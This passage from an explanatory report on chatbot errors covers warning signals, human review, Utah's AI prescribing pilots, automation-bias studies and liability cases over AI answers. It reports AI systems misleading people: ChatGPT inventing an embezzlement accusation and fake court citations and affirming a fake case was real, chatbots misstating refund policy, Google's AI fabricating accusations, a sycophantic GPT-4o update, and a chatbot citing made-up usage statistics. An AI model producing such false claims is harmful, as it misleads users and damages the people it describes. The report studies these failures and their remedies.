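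The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People did worse with the AI than without it because they accepted its mistakes, and the notes brought their accuracy back up. On the fake reviews, the notes didn't improve accuracy on the weak items. That is surprising because a review is either real or fake, so if a model is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. People apparently didn't infer this, so a note that told them what to do might have worked better than a percentage.

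For a chat model, the equivalent would be a notice such as "This assistant often misdescribes the research papers it cites. Read the passage before you rely on it." Such a notice is easy to write once a deployer has tested the system. But Blanchard and colleagues found no single experiment that compared how people treat answers in error-prone and safer subjects, so we can only guess how the notice would affect chatbot users.

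### Errors that the signal misses

A signal based on a model's confidence depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published measurements of this on factual questions and found that most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The semantic entropy detector's score of 0.79 is typical.

The signal in the opening example is better than one that scores 0.79. If confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score will catch only about 3 of the 10 wrong answers when it flags 5 of the 90 right ones. To catch 8, it would have to flag about 34 right answers as well. A user who sees 42 flags in 100 answers, most of them false alarms, may well start to ignore them.

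Withholding doubtful answers instead also has a serious drawback, because many right answers are lost with the wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that scored 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A model that scored 0.85 still had to withhold about 28%. Yona and colleagues therefore prefer hedging, which keeps the right answers available. They doubt that better methods for extracting information about errors from inside a model will work for rare facts, though some researchers think such methods could reveal more than current ones do.

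Their evidence comes mostly from older models. Gemini 4 Argon gave few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, which shows that a current model can withhold nearly all of its wrong answers on a hard test. The result doesn't show how many right answers the model also withheld.

Signals don't flag errors that the model makes with full confidence, and people may trust those errors more than they would have without any signals. The evidence is mixed. In the medical experiment, people who saw hedges on some answers did no worse on unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. But the hedges were random and there were only eight questions, so participants had no reason to learn to trust unhedged answers. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people who saw notes about the AI's weak categories seemed to rely on it more for other items. That helped them because the AI was right on 95% of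 those items, but it would have hurt them if the notes had left out a category in which the AI often failed.

Whether a signal helps therefore depends partly on what the user did before. With the detector that catches 3 errors in 10, someone who never checked anything and now checks the flagged answers catches three more errors out of every ten. Someone who used to check a random half of all answers and now checks only the flagged ones catches three instead of five. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the 82 people who looked up every question have the most to lose from such a signal, and the 63 who looked up none have the most to gain.

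## What does active management involve, and does human review catch the errors?

Flagging a doubtful answer helps only if somebody checks it. If the answer is wrong, somebody also has to find out why, or the next person to ask will get the same mistake. The provider that makes the model, the deployer and the user share this work.

### Who does what

| | Before use | During use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
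| Provider | Tests the model for the errors that matter most | Repeats the tests after every change and reads user reports | Corrects the fault or rolls back the update |
| Deployer | Decides which uses to allow, supplies vetted documents, tests with its own questions | Logs answers, audits a random sample, sends serious cases to a person | Fixes the documents or instructions, tells the people affected, informs the provider |
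| User | Decides whether the answer will be possible to check | Compares important claims with an independent source | Reports the error |

None of these parties can do the whole job. A provider can withdraw a bad update for everyone, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it doesn't know a particular shop's refund policy. The shop does, but it doesn't hear about changes to the provider's software, which can suddenly make answers worse. Only the customer knows whether the answer fits what happened with the order.

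*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards agency NIST, lists "confabulation" among twelve risks. NIST defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements, so a summary that misrepresents its source counts even if every sentence is true of something else. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. It advises organisations to monitor for confabulation, especially where a system informs consequential decisions.

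NIST lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence, under a separate risk called "human-AI configuration". The separation is useful because an organisation can reduce its model's errors and still have staff who approve the remaining ones without careful checking.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It recommends that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its tool and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own use. Named people should then keep testing the tool, more often if it informs clinical decisions than if it only helps with paperwork. The hospital should also arrange for the vendor to report updates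 that might call for an unplanned check, and should record an unsafe recommendation from the tool as it would any other patient safety event.

This advice is sensible, but hospitals follow it voluntarily, and somebody has to pay for the staff time. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, points out that it is still unclear in the United States who has to validate the models and who pays when things go wrong.

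### Preventing errors before anyone reviews them

A deployer can reduce errors that reach a reviewer by giving the model the right text to work from. In retrieval, staff choose a set of documents and software splits them into passages. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the subject in training. Blanchard and colleagues point out that retrieval and human review, unlike a disclaimer, can improve an answer before the user sees it.

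Retrieval also makes checking quicker, because a reviewer can compare the answer with a passage the organisation has already approved instead of having to find a reference for every claim.

The safeguard depends on the quality of the documents. If last year's refund policy is still in the collection, the chatbot may quote and cite it accurately but give a customer the wrong answer. Someone therefore has to be responsible for removing old versions. The deployer should also test the chatbot on questions that the documents don't answer, to see whether it declines and passes them to a person. Even when the right document is there, the model can misreport it, as models often did in the HalluHard tests with web search.

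Another inexpensive safeguard is to warn the model itself. HealthDay (2025) reports an experiment in which Mahmud Omar and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots treated the invented detail as real in 50% to 82% of cases. One described the invented "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

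The researchers then added a line telling the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. The hallucination rate fell to around 45% overall. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from about 50% to less than 25%.

That is a much larger effect than most experiments have found for warnings shown to users. This may be partly because the software includes the line in every request, while a person soon stops reading it. But every query contained something false, so the experiment can't show how often the same line would make a model reject a genuine rare disease. A deployer who adds such a line should also test it on real but obscure terms. The experiment dates from 2025 and didn't cover today's models, which may need the reminder less. Even in the best result, GPT-4o accepted nearly a quarter of the invented details, so doctors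 would still need to check its output.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The pilot is a good example of active management because the company has published a schedule for reducing human review, although the system works from a questionnaire and photographs and so isn't a typical chatbot. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review has three stages. The details below come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

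| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the system has prescribed, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

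To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The pilot also limits what the system may do. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the system treats only mild to moderate acne and prescribes only topical treatments. Clinicians take over if a patient needs anything else or isn't improving at the weekly check-ins, and Nolla reports to the state every month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its exemption from the normal rules for any service outside its proposal. The agreement also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

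Utah had already tried something similar with repeat prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. On 20 April 2026, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the system must pass any case that is complex or has conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

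An escalation rule like this is worth having, but it works only when the software detects that a case is difficult. A confident mistake on a case that looks routine doesn't trigger the rule, so only a review of routine cases can find the error.

It also matters who reviews the outputs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

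### What 500 clean cases can show

Suppose Nolla's physicians review 500 cases and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have occurred in those cases.

If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 500 cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

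(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

Finding no errors in 500 cases rules out an error rate above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | That rate applied to 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 errors |
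| 500 | 0.6% | 600 errors |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 errors |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 errors |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. There are other reasons to expect this with acne creams, because few mistakes could do serious harm. That reasoning would not apply to a trial of blood thinners, and 500 clean cases would be weak evidence for expanding it.

The calculation is also valid only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%.

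A system can also meet the 95% agreement target by luck. Suppose physicians would disagree with 8% of its prescriptions in the long run, which falls short of the target. It would still have about an 18% chance of passing with 100 patients, but only about a 1% chance with 500. The second stage is therefore a much better test than the first, although by then patients are getting prescriptions before a physician has reviewed them.

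In the third stage, the 10% sample can estimate an error rate but will miss most individual errors. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are seriously wrong. The chance that the sample includes any of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance of having sampled at least one error reaches 95% after about six months, and by then 30 patients have had a seriously wrong prescription. Reviewing every side effect should catch some errors sooner, but not those that cause no visible reaction, such as a treatment that does nothing for a condition that isn't acne.

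### Do expert reviewers notice the mistakes?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

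When the system's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. The system was simulated and had a high error rate, so these figures don't transfer directly to a hospital.

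A trial with a chat model found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

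| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. So the physicians often rejected or ignored the errors, but they missed too many for their review alone to be reliable. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

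The study's design does not support the researchers' conclusion that automation bias explains the whole gap. The comparison group had good advice and no group worked without advice, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. A third group with no recommendations would have separated the two effects.

GPT-4o is now old, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result depends mainly on whether physicians can spot a plausible mistake. Newer models may even make mistakes harder to catch, because reviewers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

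Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged from three models of different families.

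The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). This fits the evidence that a signal about a particular answer works better than a general warning. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, and the light won't catch a mistake that all three models share.

A deployer can test its own reviewers as these trials did, by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 30 out of 40, their detection rate is about 75%, give or take 13 points, and the deployer can use that figure to correct its estimate of the chatbot's error rate. The deployer must remove the planted errors before they reach customers.

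Having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's would probably also help. A physician who reads "mild acne" and then looks at the photographs may agree partly because of what she read. If Nolla's physicians see the recommendation first, the 95% agreement reflects deference as well as accuracy. The two physicians in the first stage would then be less of a safeguard than they appear, because the same suggestion could mislead both.

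### When people consult a chatbot without an expert

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no trained reviewer and must check the answers themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, decided what to do (from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance), and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

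When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these participants, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

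The transcripts show where the information got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message to the model left out important details. Participants also lost information from the model's replies. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often.

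Participants were also poor at telling the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions that participants listed at the end were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

Some of the failures came from the model rather than the participants. Two people sent it very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A layperson has no obvious way to tell which advice is wrong.

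The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and Bean and colleagues didn't test newer models. They expect those models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will do better too. A current model might ask more questions before it answers, which would address one of the problems. It might also give longer answers with more suggestions to choose from.

The results show that providers can't rely on benchmarks or simulated patients to test a medical chatbot. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

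People with some medical training can benefit much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a model chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. Students probably know which symptoms to report and can understand the reply. But the trial did not test whether the students would have caught the model's mistakes.

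*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they miss an error. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make plausible mistakes, such as giving wrong admission prices, and to defend them.

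Participants who let more errors through relied more on the chatbot. They copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and in the ranking task they went back to the chatbot for each item. Participants who let fewer errors through pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task carefully before consulting the chatbot, and in the ranking task they read its answer and then finished the list themselves.

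Some participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but still accepted its wrong answer. They were checking with the same source that had made the mistake, and it could only reassure them because the researchers had instructed it to persist. An ordinary chatbot may change its answer when challenged, but that is no better as a check if it does so whether the answer was right or wrong.

These are correlations in a fairly small group with a 15-minute limit on each task. People who read first and paste less may simply be more careful, so telling everyone else to paste less might change nothing. Liu and colleagues also tested only GPT-4. Still, an employer could try the easiest of these habits by having staff read the source document before they ask for a summary.

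### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking a chat model's output takes time, and people usually use chat models to save time. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median time per case was 519 seconds with the model and 565 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and access to the model didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, so on some tasks a reviewer who overrules the model may remove more right answers than wrong ones.

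Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things: the time it takes (C), the share of answers that are wrong (e), the share of wrong answers that the check catches (d), and the cost of an error that gets through (L). If C and L are both in minutes, the check pays for itself when

e × d × L > C

If a five-minute check catches 60% of errors and 3% of answers are wrong, the check is worth doing when an error would take more than 5/(0.03 × 0.6), or about 278, minutes to put right. By that standard, a tax return may be worth checking, but a list of film recommendations is not. If a better model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the threshold rises to nearly 28 hours. As models improve, it therefore makes sense to check fewer routine answers but to keep checking those where an error could harm somebody's health or lose them their home.

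The time a model saves also depends on the kind of error the reader has to find. The figures in this table are made up but plausible.

| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with the model, including checks | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter from facts the writer knows | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Summarise a contract and check the dates and sums | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| Summarise a contract and check that nothing important is missing | 40 | 42 | −2 |

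A reader can find a wrong date by looking up one clause, but has to read the whole contract to find an omission, which is the work the model was meant to save. In that case it would be better to use the model for a narrower task, such as finding every clause that mentions termination, and to read those clauses in full.

The number of answers can also determine how much a company is able to review. If its chatbot gives 2,000 answers a day and each takes five minutes to review, checking them all needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. One person can review about 100. If 3% of the answers are wrong, that person can expect to find at most three of the day's 60 errors, and the rest will reach customers. Over a few weeks, though, those finds are enough to show which subjects produce errors. A company that can't accept that many missed errors should have staff, not the chatbot, answer questions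 on the subjects where errors do the most harm. For a refund policy, the chatbot could show the relevant paragraph word for word instead of explaining it.

Narrow uses of AI tend to expand. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns that approval of one use in healthcare can quickly lead to "a much larger presence" than anyone first envisioned. Utah has already let another company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric medications. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Each of these uses would need its own review from the first patient, because 500 adult acne cases without an error are almost no evidence of how often the system would get an infection wrong.

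## Who is responsible for a wrong answer, and does a disclaimer change that?

When a wrong answer gets past every check and does harm, the loss may fall on the provider, the deployer, the user who relied on the answer, or a person the answer was about. Companies often cite their disclaimers to argue that they shouldn't bear the loss. So far, a disclaimer has helped a company most when the reader had seen it and didn't believe the answer anyway.

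### The argument that a warning shifts responsibility

The argument is that the user is responsible for what followed because the company had warned that answers may be wrong, and the user could have checked this one with reasonable effort but chose to rely on it without checking. A swimmer who dives in beside a "shallow water" sign likewise bears at least part of the blame.

The first premise is only weakly true of most chatbots. The notice under a chat box appears below right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't mark the wrong ones the way a "shallow water" sign marks shallow water. Experiments have found that such notices rarely change what people do. A company could reply that it has to inform people, not persuade them, and that is fair to users who understand the risk and ignore it. But if the company knows that most people will ignore the notice, it can foresee the harm, which is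 usually a reason to take more care.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the question. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but someone with chest pain and no doctor may have only a search engine to check an answer against. It also matters who can check with the least effort. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 2,000 customers the wrong refund rule. If each customer took five minutes to find and read the policy, they would spend about 167 hours in total, while one employee could compare the chatbot's answer with the policy in less than an hour. When nobody could have predicted the question, the user may be better placed to check than the company. A provider can't check in advance what its model will write about every lawsuit ever filed, but a journalist who has the court papers can read them.

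The third premise holds only if the user had a real choice. A customer who can reach a company only through its chatbot has little choice about using it. Companies also promote chatbots as a way to save time, and much of that saving disappears if users check every answer.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the company is free of responsibility. A company can warn users about wrong answers and still have a duty to reduce them, just as a shop that puts out a wet-floor sign still has to mop the floor. Two parties can be at fault for the same loss, and courts in many countries divide the damages between them.

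| Who is harmed | Warned? | Able to check cheaply? | Chose to rely on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer who files an invented citation | Yes | Yes, in a legal database | Yes |
| A customer who gets the wrong refund rule | Perhaps | Sometimes, but the company could do it more cheaply | Yes, if there was another way to ask |
| A person without a doctor who asks about symptoms | In general terms | Often not | Partly |
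| A business that a chatbot falsely accuses in a reply to somebody else | No | No | No |

A better defence of leaving most of the risk with users rests on autonomy and access. Adults are entitled to use an imperfect source, as they do with online forums and well-meaning friends. If providers had to pay for every error, they would probably train their models to decline most questions about law, medicine and money. This would most hurt people who can't afford a professional, because they would lose the only advice they can get.

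This is a good argument against making even careful companies pay for every error, but a poor one for excusing careless companies, because a duty to take reasonable care wouldn't force anyone to withdraw a useful service. It also depends on access being helpful. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used a chatbot to work through medical scenarios did no better than people who used their ordinary sources.

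Autonomy is no defence in the last row of the table. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI-generated answer that falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company alleges that Google's tool made this up and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to a state court.

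Wolf River didn't ask the question, see a warning or choose to rely on the answer. Its customers might have seen a warning, but they can't accept a risk to somebody else's reputation. The model's provider can argue only that the disclaimer reduces the damage by making readers doubt the accusation. If 100 customers would have left and the warning prompts ten of them to check and stay, the business still loses 90.

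### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was in a similar position but had suffered much less harm. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. It then produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

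Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons.

First, she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and he had seen repeated disclaimers and specific warnings about this document. Walters had argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, which people expect to give them facts, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

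Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a model known to hallucinate, but the judge replied that under that standard even the most careful developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge counted OpenAI's warnings and its work on reducing hallucinations as evidence against malice.

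Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI with the first two reasons, but OpenAI did not have to win on the disclaimers alone. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman considers the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such cases. He also worries about judging OpenAI by its industry's practices, because a company of its size largely sets those practices.

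In *AI one year on*, Tedone (2026) argues that the first reason may become harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more. That seems right, because the more often a model is correct, the more reasonable it is to believe what it writes, including the occasional false accusation. A disclaimer could therefore lose some of its legal force as models improve.

A case in Delaware may test this on facts less favourable to the company. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements he says its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, of having a criminal record and of taking part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person would have relied on the answers.

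In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to rule for Google on the basis of its disclaimers. She wrote that she couldn't assess them without evidence of their wording, their prominence and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Delaware also doesn't require a claimant to prove that a reader believed the statement, so a claim could still succeed if the reader was as sceptical as Riehl. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the false answer in advance.

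This ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage, the judge had to accept any allegation that could be true, including one that Google's AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. That number is poor evidence because it came from the chatbot itself, and a model can make up statistics about its own use. The Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's claim early on, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, but he still lost.

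### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who relies on a company's own chatbot has a simpler claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

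The chatbot's answer was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page explaining that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether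 on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Moffatt could have found the error with one click, so the case is a good test of the premise about checking. Rivers rejected that premise because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part to trust.

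The case doesn't settle what a disclaimer would have done, because the decision doesn't mention one. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them. A company that put a clear warning beside the answer might have a better argument that the customer was unreasonable to rely on it, but it would still have to explain why it published an answer it was telling customers not to use.

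Blanchard and colleagues cite Moffatt as a sign that disclosing the risk of errors gives an organisation only limited protection. They suggest that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify the output. Their view fits Moffatt better than Walters, where the warnings helped the defendant. Moffatt is also a small-claims decision, so it carries little authority elsewhere, though its reasoning is easy to apply to any shop or bank with a chatbot.

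### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court went further in a case about people who had never used the product. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The text described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected it with companies accused of luring people into subscriptions.

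No such connection existed. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyer resubmitted the complaint through an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

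On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts have usually treated a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. This court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. Google's AI had written them in its own words and structure, and they contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages.

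At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it by following the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German press law already protects people from false headlines on the same principle, because many readers never read the article. The court added that the overviews would lose much of their claimed usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

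The overviews were labeled as AI, but the court found no indication to readers that the content might be unreliable. A prominent warning could therefore have changed how readers understood the text. It probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the court's main reasoning doesn't depend on whether readers were warned.

The court was also concerned that the publishers had no one else to sue. The operators of the linked websites had never made the false claims, so they had nothing to withdraw. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a person harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no remedy against anyone.

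The different outcomes in Munich and Georgia partly reflect different legal claims. The publishers wanted an order to stop, for which German law doesn't require proof of fault, while Walters wanted damages. Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publishers lost on two points because one allegation wasn't damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google and another didn't appear in the overviews.

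Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability unusual. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That may describe the design accurately, but it doesn't address the finding that the crucial claim appeared on none of the linked pages. Google planned to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), so a higher court may take a different view.

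On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. It reasoned that users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds this approach closer to how European law has long treated intermediaries. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different kinds of claim. But the Berlin reasoning applies less well to a falsehood that appears on none of the summarised websites.

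The practical lesson of the Munich case is that a company running a chatbot needs a complaints address that somebody reads, even if it displays a disclaimer. The court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone objected. Once the publishers had objected, Google could have compared the overview with its own sources, but it didn't. Starbuck's case may also depend partly on what Google did after his letters.

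### Professionals who pass on invented material

The argument that a disclaimer shifts responsibility to the user is most convincing when the user is a professional. A lawyer has seen the disclaimer, can look up a case in minutes and charges the client for doing so. American lawyers who sign a court filing also certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT had answered yes. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance wasn't inherently improper, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the citations and for standing by them after the court questioned whether the cases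 existed.

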